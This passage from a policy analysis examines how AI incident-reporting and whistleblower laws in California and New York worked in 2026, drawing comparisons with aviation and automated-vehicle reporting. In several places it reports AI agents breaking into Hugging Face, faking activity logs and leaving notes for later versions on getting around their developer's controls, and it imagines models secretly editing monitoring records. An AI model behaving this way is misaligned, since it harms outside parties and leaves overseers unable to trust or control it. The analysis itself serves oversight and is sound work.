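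Later that June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had apparently not got past committee, judging by the comparison of the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

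The U.S. Senate bill differs from SB 53 mainly in its threshold. It covers reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

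The bill would also protect far more people, including contractors, former employees and former contractors, and it isn't limited to the developers of the most powerful models. Workers could report concerns to any member of Congress. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if no theft or injury had occurred. This would include weak protection of a frontier model's weights, which an employee could report under SB 53 only as a catastrophic danger or a violation.

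The remedies are also more definite. A worker would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

California's law would still matter if the bill passed, because the bill's definition of a violation covers only breaches of federal law. An engineer who reported that a company had broken its published safety plan, without alleging serious danger, would have to rely on California's protections.

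## Whether employees have used the protections

By early December 2026, no retaliation claim or whistleblower report to the attorney general under SB 53 had become public. Employees of AI companies did warn of dangers during the year, but most of the known warnings went to executives, reporters or the public.

| Warning or disclosure | Where it went | Would SB 53 have protected the speaker? | Did officials know before the public? |
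|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees said OpenAI was doing too little about security | Company executives | Possibly | No sign of it |
| An anonymous OpenAI insider said incidents related to the Hugging Face intrusion had been happening for a while | The public | No | No sign of it |
| An Anthropic researcher quit over AI's safety risks | The public | No | No sign of it |
| More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for slower development | Open letter | No | No sign of it |
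| Three OpenAI researchers allegedly shared confidential information | An outside safety organisation | Probably not | Not known |

### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried about how the company was handling its newest models and thought it wasn't doing enough about security. The executives ignored them, according to a New York Times article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026).

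SB 53 can protect a complaint to top executives, but whether it protected these two depends on their jobs, what they wrote, and when they wrote it. If they worked on security, LawAI's broad reading of "covered employee" would include them. Their complaint would also need to concern a catastrophic danger or a violation, such as OpenAI failing to take security measures promised in its published safety plan. "Months before" July could mean late 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

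These emails weaken the claim that the law gives early warning. Two people inside the company saw a problem in time, but neither is known to have told an official. If the emails date from 2026 and the two were covered employees, they could have sent the same complaint to the attorney general. He could then have asked OpenAI, before the tests went wrong, how it monitored its models. This might not have prevented the intrusion, because a general complaint about security would not have warned him that agents would attack another company.

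Such emails can still be useful afterwards. The attorney general's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A written warning to executives could help prove that knowledge.

The anonymous insider made a more specific claim in the summer of 2026, saying that related incidents had been happening for a while and that agents had left notes in OpenAI's systems telling future versions of themselves how to get around the company's controls. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* gives a similar account of escape plans left for future models, drawing on a Reuters report that cites people familiar with the matter. The insider may have been one of those people, so the two accounts don't necessarily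 confirm each other. But OpenAI's August report, which included sightings from May, supported the general claim that related incidents had been happening for a while.

SB 53 would not have protected the insider for telling the press or the public, so anonymity was the insider's only protection. A member of the safety staff who took the same information to the attorney general would have had a much better case for protection. The attorney general could also have demanded the notes themselves, which a newspaper can't.

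### Resignations and an open letter

Other employees objected under their own names. Mission Local reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had just quit publicly over AI's safety risks, and that the company's lead safeguards researcher had left in February. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. The letter may be Pacing the Frontier, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

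These actions give officials a sense of how worried people in the industry are, and a legislator might reasonably give that some weight. But a call for slower development doesn't identify a model for an investigator to examine or a safety promise that a company has broken. Someone who resigns in protest may know those details but withhold them because of a confidentiality agreement. A covered employee could still give them to the attorney general, but would be safer doing so before leaving, since SB 53 doesn't mention former employees.

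### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). Press reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information, some of it about the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI later called their conduct a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

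The three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, give different explanations for each of them:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's study of the Hugging Face intrusion. He says he tried to follow company policies that were still being written during the investigation.
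- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that directors and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she had asked for the access to be removed, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

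Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, but the three people it fired probably weren't whistleblowers in the legal sense. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that California protects employees who go to the government or raise concerns within the company, but he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. He withheld judgement on whether the firings were right, because it wasn't known what the three had shared or with whom.

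Balesni might have a better claim than the other two because he was also talking to OpenAI's own executives and directors, so he could argue that OpenAI dismissed him partly for warning them of a catastrophic danger. But this would be hard to argue from his own account. He believed that senior people supported his work, and he says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

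Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Anyone can found such a group, and a company would have little control over its secrets if employees could legally give them to any organisation that calls itself a safety group. But outside investigators found some of the most important facts about the July intrusion, such as the faked activity logs, and the state learned more from their published study than from any publicly known report under SB 53. A narrower rule could protect employees who give relevant information to an evaluator the company has hired or invited in.

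Korbak and colleagues also say that the dismissals have made staff still at OpenAI afraid to speak up. They argue that nobody knows where the limits are if conduct that was normal one month can get people fired the next. They have an interest in this account, and OpenAI has defended its decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). But staff could be afraid even if OpenAI was right about all three, because they can't see the evidence either.

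Fear could either reduce or increase employees' reports to the state. Frightened employees may say nothing to anyone, or they may conclude that informal conversations with outside researchers have become too risky and go to the attorney general instead, because the law protects them there.

### How companies' policies rate

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives the most detailed comparison of companies' whistleblowing policies. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators. Three of these, all under governance and accountability, concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raise concerns.

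| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Seven experts on AI and its governance gave the grades, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and nearly half of its 34 questions were about whistleblowing policies. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic's unusual corporate structure may have helped it get a B, so the grade isn't for its whistleblowing policy alone.

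The panel wasn't entirely disinterested. Its members included Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the later Hugging Face intrusion or OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers four months after the cutoff.

The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways. Under SB 53, such a contract can't block a covered employee's report to the attorney general, but the company may still be able to enforce it against someone who talks to a reporter. An employee who sees that happen to a colleague may not realise that the law treats reports to the attorney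 general differently.

The index also recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all Chinese companies, establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. American companies that SB 53 covers as large developers must now have an internal channel, so it is more useful to know whether their staff trust it. The index doesn't measure this because it surveyed companies and not their employees, and a company may accurately describe its hotline without knowing that its safety researchers would never use it.

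### Reading the silence

The first official evidence should come from California's attorney general. Starting on 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires him to produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the warnings he receives from covered employees. Until then, the lack of any known warnings could have several explanations, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
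|---|---|
| Few employees see a danger serious enough to report | In an anonymous survey, safety staff say they have seen nothing that meets the legal test |
| Employees are afraid | Staff who saw a serious danger and knew they could report it say they kept quiet to protect their jobs or shares |
| Employees don't know about the channel, or whether it covers them | Few staff can say who may receive a protected report |
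| Employees are using the channel confidentially | The attorney general's count includes reports that the public never heard about |
| Employees prefer other routes | People who went to reporters or outside researchers say they considered the attorney general and decided against it |

Employees very likely had concerns in 2026, given the warnings they made elsewhere, but they may have seen little that met SB 53's definition of danger. Someone who noticed agents leaving each other messages in May could have been alarmed without having reasonable grounds to expect a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. In that case, the high threshold would explain the silence better than a lack of courage would.

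The evidence on whether employees fear retaliation is mixed. The OpenAI insider stayed anonymous, but hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the industry down. Signing with 393 colleagues is much safer than filing a complaint that only one person on a small team could have written, so the petition is weak evidence of whether people would report alone.

The easiest explanation to check for any lack of use of the protections is that employees don't know about them. Any company that uses the annual written notice knows exactly how many people it regards as covered, and the attorney general could ask for that number. If a company with thousands of staff had notified only twelve, that would explain much of the lack of use. A survey would still need to include contractors and employees outside the safety team, who may see dangers without having the same protection.

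Employees may have used the protections confidentially. A whistleblower who wants to keep working in AI has good reason never to mention the report. The attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An employee's tip could have helped with either. The complaint takes its count of control failures from OpenAI's own admission, which is weak evidence against a tip, but investigators may leave a source out of a complaint to protect them.

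The public record best fits the explanation that employees prefer other routes, but that record is biased, because warnings to reporters become public and warnings to the attorney general usually don't. Some employees may also want to change public opinion, which a confidential report to the attorney general can't do, however well the hotline works. CBS News has covered testimony by someone it calls an "Anthropic whistleblower", who stood by an earlier warning about AI.

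The number of employee reports in the attorney general's summary will mean little without dates. If he received five reports in 2026, all after OpenAI's admission on 21 July, employees were mostly adding to what officials could already read in the news. Two reports from the spring would be much better evidence of early warning, even though they didn't prevent the intrusion. The law doesn't require the attorney general to make that distinction, but he could do so without identifying anyone by stating how many reports described a problem before it became public.

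## The offices that receive the reports

An incident report is useful only if the officials who read it can understand it, get answers to their questions and act on what they learn. In California, Cal OES receives companies' reports, the attorney general enforces the law and hears from employees, and the Department of Technology reviews some of the law's definitions. New York is giving almost all the work except lawsuits to one new office in its Department of Financial Services (DFS).

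| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES, an emergency agency | A new office in DFS, a financial regulator |
| Where the money comes from | State and federal funds | Fees on large frontier developers |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | General, and may consider further reporting requirements |
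| Power to demand more information | None for Cal OES in SB 53, though the attorney general can issue subpoenas | Can ask for more in developers' disclosure statements, and probably by rule |
| Fines the office can impose itself | None | $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| Penalties the attorney general can seek | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million |

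### Why the reports don't go to the attorneys general

Until late in the negotiations, both bills would have sent incident reports to the state's attorney general. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an August draft of SB 53 in which the attorney general would have set up the reporting system, reviewed the reports and had some authority to update the law by regulation. By mid-September, legislators had made Cal OES the recipient instead and dropped that authority. In New York, the December deal with Governor Hochul replaced the attorney general with DFS as the recipient, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

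There is a decent case for sending the reports to Cal OES. A company's lawyers will probably be less nervous about writing to an office that can't sue the company, even if the attorney general may see the report later. Cal OES also suits most of the incidents that SB 53 covers, because they involve casualties. If a terrorist used a model's help to release a nerve agent, the state would need to coordinate hospitals and police quickly, which Cal OES does routinely. DFS, which supervises banks and insurers, would have to ask another agency to do it.

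DFS is the better fit when a developer catches a model faking its logs and nobody has been hurt. With no emergency to coordinate, the work is to study the company's controls, perhaps for months, and press for improvements. Early warning needs this kind of work, which is closer to how a regulator treats a bank with weak risk controls.

Cal OES belongs to the governor's office, and the DFS office will report to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. Both attorneys general, by contrast, are elected. A governor who lost interest in AI could therefore neglect the reports more easily than stop the attorneys general from suing.

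### California: a large agency with one AI adviser

The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for Cal OES, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). These totals overstate the agency's capacity for AI work. About $2.4 billion and 641 of the positions were for a programme that handles grants and disaster funding, and another 533 were for emergency management. Tina Curry of Cal OES told a budget hearing that the governor had proposed three changes at the agency to carry out laws already passed, according to a CalMatters transcript. SB 53 may have been one of those laws, but the totals don't show how many people work on it.

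Cal OES gained a specialist, Michael Chen, in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. He came through a residency program run by the California Council on Science and Technology, which also sent Justin Norman to the Department of Technology. The council has placed more than 200 scientists in state government over 17 years (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*).

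Chen's background suits the job unusually well. He came from METR, which later co-wrote the independent study of the Hugging Face intrusion. There he helped review a developer's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI agents, and contributed to a catalogue of cases where agents went beyond what their operators intended. At Cal OES he is responsible for critical safety incidents and the risks of developers' internal use of AI. With his experience, he should be able to tell when a quarterly summary leaves out something important.

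But he is one adviser on a residency, and he had been there only a few weeks when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The office could lose this expertise when he leaves. He has also advised leading developers on their safety frameworks, so he may have to assess work he helped to shape. That risk seems worth accepting, since people who have never worked with these companies would struggle to judge what they write.

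An adviser can tell Cal OES that a company's account doesn't make sense, but SB 53 gives the agency no power to make the company explain. The agency also cannot add near misses to the list of reportable incidents. According to AGORA's text of the law, Cal OES may make regulations under it only to accept a federal reporting standard at least as strict as California's. A developer that chose to follow such a standard would then count as complying with the state's reporting duty.

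This power has had little practical value so far, because no such federal standard existed when Davis Polk compared the two laws in 2026. Using it could reduce what the state learns, because the federal standard wouldn't have to require reports to California and SB 53 doesn't require companies to send Cal OES a copy of their federal reports. New York has almost the same provision but requires companies to send the state a copy at the same time as the federal report.

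Cal OES can still explain how it reads the existing definition. It has briefed developers on the subject, but its public page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, refers readers to the text of the bill for more information. The bill's text won't help an engineer trying to work out what "loss of control" means.

The Department of Technology has a narrower task. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, it must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It has to consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could check, which is difficult because they usually can't see how much computing power went into a model. The department could also suggest a better test than revenue for a "well-resourced" company, so that the law covers start-ups that have raised billions but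 sell little.

The legislature can ignore these recommendations, and the required review doesn't cover the definition of an incident. Another part of the state government, the Government Operations Agency, has taken that up. In November 2026, after consulting Cal OES, it recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

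California's strongest powers belong to the attorney general, Rob Bonta. Only he can seek penalties under SB 53, and he can subpoena documents, as he did from OpenAI in September. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that, before the law took effect, he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". They would help enforce all the state's AI laws, including those on chatbots and deepfakes, so they would spend only part of their time on frontier models.

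Under this division of labour, Cal OES reads the reports but can't compel answers. The attorney general can, but needs a reason to start asking. A worrying summary of internal risks should be reason enough, but the law's sharing rules don't mention those summaries, so Cal OES has no clear authority to pass one on.

### Sorting the reports

Companies are unlikely to file enough reports to overwhelm anyone, because SB 53 covers so few of them. But a single news story about a frightening chatbot could bring in hundreds of complaints from the public. A report from a security researcher who has found a frontier developer's agents inside someone else's servers might be among them.

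Even a few company reports could be hard to rank. Suppose Cal OES receives two on the same day. In one, a model running factory machinery stopped following its operator's commands and broke a worker's arm. In the other, a model secretly edited its developer's monitoring records, and nobody was hurt. Officials may learn much more about the danger of a catastrophe from the edited records, even though the injury looks more urgent on a short form. They would need to ask whether the model that edited the records is still running, what the edits concealed and whether other developers use the same monitoring. Cal OES was still writing its procedures for such decisions in August.

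*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, treats this sorting as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It argues that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The study recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

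That recommendation is hard to meet through better sorting alone, because even the best procedure will have few serious incidents to sort if the definition keeps most of them out of the portal. The study also describes "trust but verify" as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. The text of SB 53 fits the objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation better than it fits this description, since it contains no audits or inspections. California can verify a company's claims if it opens an investigation, but that isn't a routine check.

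Specialists are also scarce, as the career moves of three people who worked on the Carnegie study show. Chen has since joined Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. States have to recruit expert staff from the same small group as the companies they oversee, and they can rarely match the companies' pay.

### New York: an office that companies pay for

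The final text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, funds New York's office by requiring large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the act. MultiState notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of RAISE had this provision. The arrangement is routine for DFS, which has told the New York State Assembly that it funds itself entirely through charges on the institutions it regulates. DFS regulates more than 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets.

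The office should cost AI companies very little. If it had 20 staff and cost $5 million a year, and six companies split that equally, each would pay about $830,000, less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The act doesn't define a pro rata share, so DFS might instead divide the cost in proportion to revenue.

Under this arrangement, the office won't have to compete with schools and hospitals for tax money, which matters because it may go years without a visible success. But it will depend financially on a few very powerful companies. That dependence is less worrying because the companies can't lawfully refuse to pay, though they will probably lobby against any budget that looks large to them.

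Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The statement names the company, its New York offices, its main owners and three people officials can contact. A company without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives the office no express power to turn a company down.

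Most of this information is dull, but some of it will be useful. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should help settle who counts as a large frontier developer. Outside estimates for California have ranged from one company to eight. Officials will also know whom to call when they read an alarming report, though the law requires the contact only to receive inquiries, not to answer them. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could try to use the form to ask for more, such as which unreleased models a company is running.

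The office's most important power is to make whatever rules it needs to carry out the act. It may also "consider" further requirements to report or publish information. The act's examples include reporting information from after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. A rule could therefore require a company to follow its brief first report with a full one or to name the model involved, and it might also require the company to give officials an unredacted safety framework. The original RAISE Act would have given the attorney general access to unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState, but the final version only requires companies to keep the parts they redact.

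The office's power to require reports of near misses is much less certain. It can't rewrite the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it could try to require a separate quarterly list of cases in which a model escaped its developer's controls without hurting anyone. The act's examples are "not limited to" those it names, which favours the office. But a company could argue that the power to "consider" a requirement isn't a power to impose one, and that an agency shouldn't restore by rule a wider definition that New York's legislators gave up in negotiations. A court could reasonably rule for either side, so the office might prefer to start with a legally safer requirement.

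If such a rule survived, the attorney general could probably enforce it. The act's penalties apply to a large developer that fails to send any document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", and a list required by the office's rules would arguably qualify.

None of this can happen quickly, because the office's powers take effect on the same day as the companies' duties and the act has no clause letting it adopt rules earlier. Rules will also need a period of public comment, according to Davis Polk. DFS can presumably hire staff and draft forms in advance, and it needs to, because large developers must file their disclosure statements from the first day. But neither Davis Polk's account, written after the final signing in March, nor *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, published in a law journal that summer, mentions a director, a budget or a draft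 rule. For most of 2027, New York's system may be about as limited as California's, apart from the shorter deadline. California already has a working portal, an expert adviser and an attorney general who has investigated a developer.

### The price of silence

Either state can seek $1 million from a company the first time it hides an incident. The penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and for a company at that threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers face no penalty for failing to report incidents or for lying about catastrophic risk.

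The expected cost is even lower because a company might not get caught. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the attorney general will find out, the expected fine is at most $100,000. That amount might be higher if a court treated each day of failing to report as a separate violation, but neither law defines a violation that way.

New York's fine for operating without a disclosure statement is also small. At $1,000 a day, it comes to $365,000 a year, which could be less than a company's share of the office's costs. But a company can't save money by refusing to pay its share, because the office can add the unpaid amount to the fine.

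A company would probably worry less about the size of the penalty than about the lawsuits, hearings and lost customers that discovery could bring. The duty to report adds to that pressure because it makes silence illegal, which gives the attorney general grounds to investigate and employees a protected reason to speak. But all of this pressure depends on someone finding out what the company failed to report.

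In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. Incident reports are confidential, so even she, the chair of the committee that examined the bill, couldn't tell. Cal OES can easily detect only one kind of violation, a missing summary of risk from internal use, because those summaries are due on a schedule, but it would still need to know which companies owe one.

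If a company didn't report an incident, the state would have to learn of it some other way. The victim might notice, as Hugging Face did. An employee might report it. The company might tell the European Union, whose officials could ask why California hadn't heard. A deception that stayed inside the company's own systems would have no outside victim, so the state would depend almost entirely on employees to report it, and many of them have weak legal protection.

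### The Midas Project's complaint

Outsiders can do more when a company breaks a published promise. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's safety plan, and SB 53 obliges the company to follow it.

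The plan calls for safeguards on models in that category to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke the law by violating its own plan.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

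The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI's statement only explained what the plan had always meant, as its defence implies, the company didn't have to do this. But if a company can narrow its promises by calling them ambiguous in a later document, the duty to keep them barely constrains it. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a plan. It would also be strange to give the benefit of the doubt to the company that wrote the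 unclear sentence.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. If the attorney general sued over the release, he would have to explain publicly how he interprets the plan. If he decided OpenAI was right, he wouldn't have to tell anyone, and other companies would learn nothing about how precise their own plans must be.

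The faked activity logs in the Hugging Face intrusion five months later make the dispute over safeguards against deception seem more substantive, though they don't prove the Midas Project right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Midas Project could make its case because the plan, the safety report and Altman's statement were all public. Such a group can compare what a company promised with what it says it did, but it can't do this for an incident the company never mentioned. The complaint is therefore evidence that outsiders can help enforce the publishing rules, but very little evidence that they can enforce the reporting duty.

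Even if someone uncovers a hidden incident, the evidence may already be gone. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. Both SB 53 and RAISE require a company to keep the parts it redacts from a published safety document for five years, but neither has a similar rule for the activity logs of a model that has escaped from a test. Companies generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but a company that has told nobody about an incident may not expect one. New York's office could probably use its rulemaking power to require developers to keep such logs, while California would need a new law.

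## What older reporting systems suggest

Reporting duties are new in AI but old in other dangerous industries, where results have varied widely. A confidential reporting programme for US aviation receives thousands of reports a month, while a railway programme closely modelled on it has attracted few companies.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with robust, well-documented reporting, so their sample leans towards successful systems, and they did not weigh the full costs against the benefits. Their framework describes reporting systems along seven dimensions. The two state laws compare on these dimensions as follows.

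| Dimension | Options | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Both | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users or the public, usually to a government agency | Developers and the public to Cal OES; covered employees to the attorney general | Developers and the public to the DFS office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mostly safety; theft of weights only if someone is hurt | Same |
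| How close the risk came to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm, plus some deception; internal-use summaries may describe hazards | Same |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for others | Same |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government, a yearly summary, possible lawsuits | Same, plus new rules |

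The first row is the most unusual. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer what went wrong. California only partly separates learning from accountability, because Cal OES may pass reports to the attorney general.

### Aviation's near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

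The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, responded by paying NASA to run a separate system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think unsafe, however minor, and NASA has no power to punish them.

Pilots also benefit personally from reporting. If a pilot breaks a rule but reports the incident to NASA within ten days, the FAA will still find a violation but waive the penalty. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts, mostly former pilots, controllers or mechanics, may phone the reporter to clarify details, and they remove anything that could identify the person.

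The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but people often act anyway. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. Reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans distracting activities during critical parts of a flight.

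NASA is praising its own programme, and it concedes that nobody can count the accidents the programme prevented. But Wei and Heim report that experts often treat the programme as the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

A good design alone doesn't make a reporting system succeed. NASA also runs a confidential programme for railways, modelled on the aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. One likely reason aviation did better is that the FAA involved the industry early in designing its system. Another is that pilots can report to NASA whatever their airline thinks, while the railway programme depends on companies agreeing to take part.

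### Crashes of automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the system most like California's, because it requires a limited set of companies to report on a new technology. Since June 2021 it has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the order "an early-warning mechanism". The order covered 106 companies in May 2026, and the agency expected about 9,574 reports and updates a year.

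A company must report within five days if a crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies have extra duties for fully automated vehicles, including monthly reports of many less serious crashes. A "crash" is any physical impact that allegedly causes damage or injury, so a company can tell whether one has occurred without forecasting anything. The reporting period starts when the company hears an allegation, even if it comes from a news story and the company hasn't checked the facts. If California started its reporting period the same way, a developer couldn't postpone its deadline by prolonging a legal review.

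NHTSA staff read the reports to decide what to investigate, and the agency says reports on driver-assistance systems have informed numerous investigations. It also publishes most of the data every month. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) used the published data to analyse 1,493 crashes in which automated driving had been switched on.

The best-known test of the order came in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. NHTSA's *Consent Order* sets out how Cruise reported this:

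- **3 October:** Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the aftermath. It then filed its first report, which left out the dragging.
- **11 October:** Its second report left out the dragging too.
- **3 November:** An updated report described the dragging for the first time.

Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, to give NHTSA two years of extra reports on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures, and to meet with the agency every 90 days. California's Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500 over the same incident, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles hurt Cruise far more by withdrawing its licence to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Fortune (2024) reports. The company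 later closed.

Cruise's omission was easy to prove because NHTSA's form requires "post-crash details" and the agency had the video. SB 53 requires only a short and plain statement of the incident. If a developer reported that its agent had broken into a company but left out that the agent had then deleted the company's backups, officials might struggle to notice the omission or to show that it made the report unlawful.

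The fines were also of the same order as the maximum penalties in SB 53 and RAISE, so larger fines aren't the main thing the states lack. California could take Cruise's cars off the road because they needed a licence, but SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend a model if its developer hides an incident.

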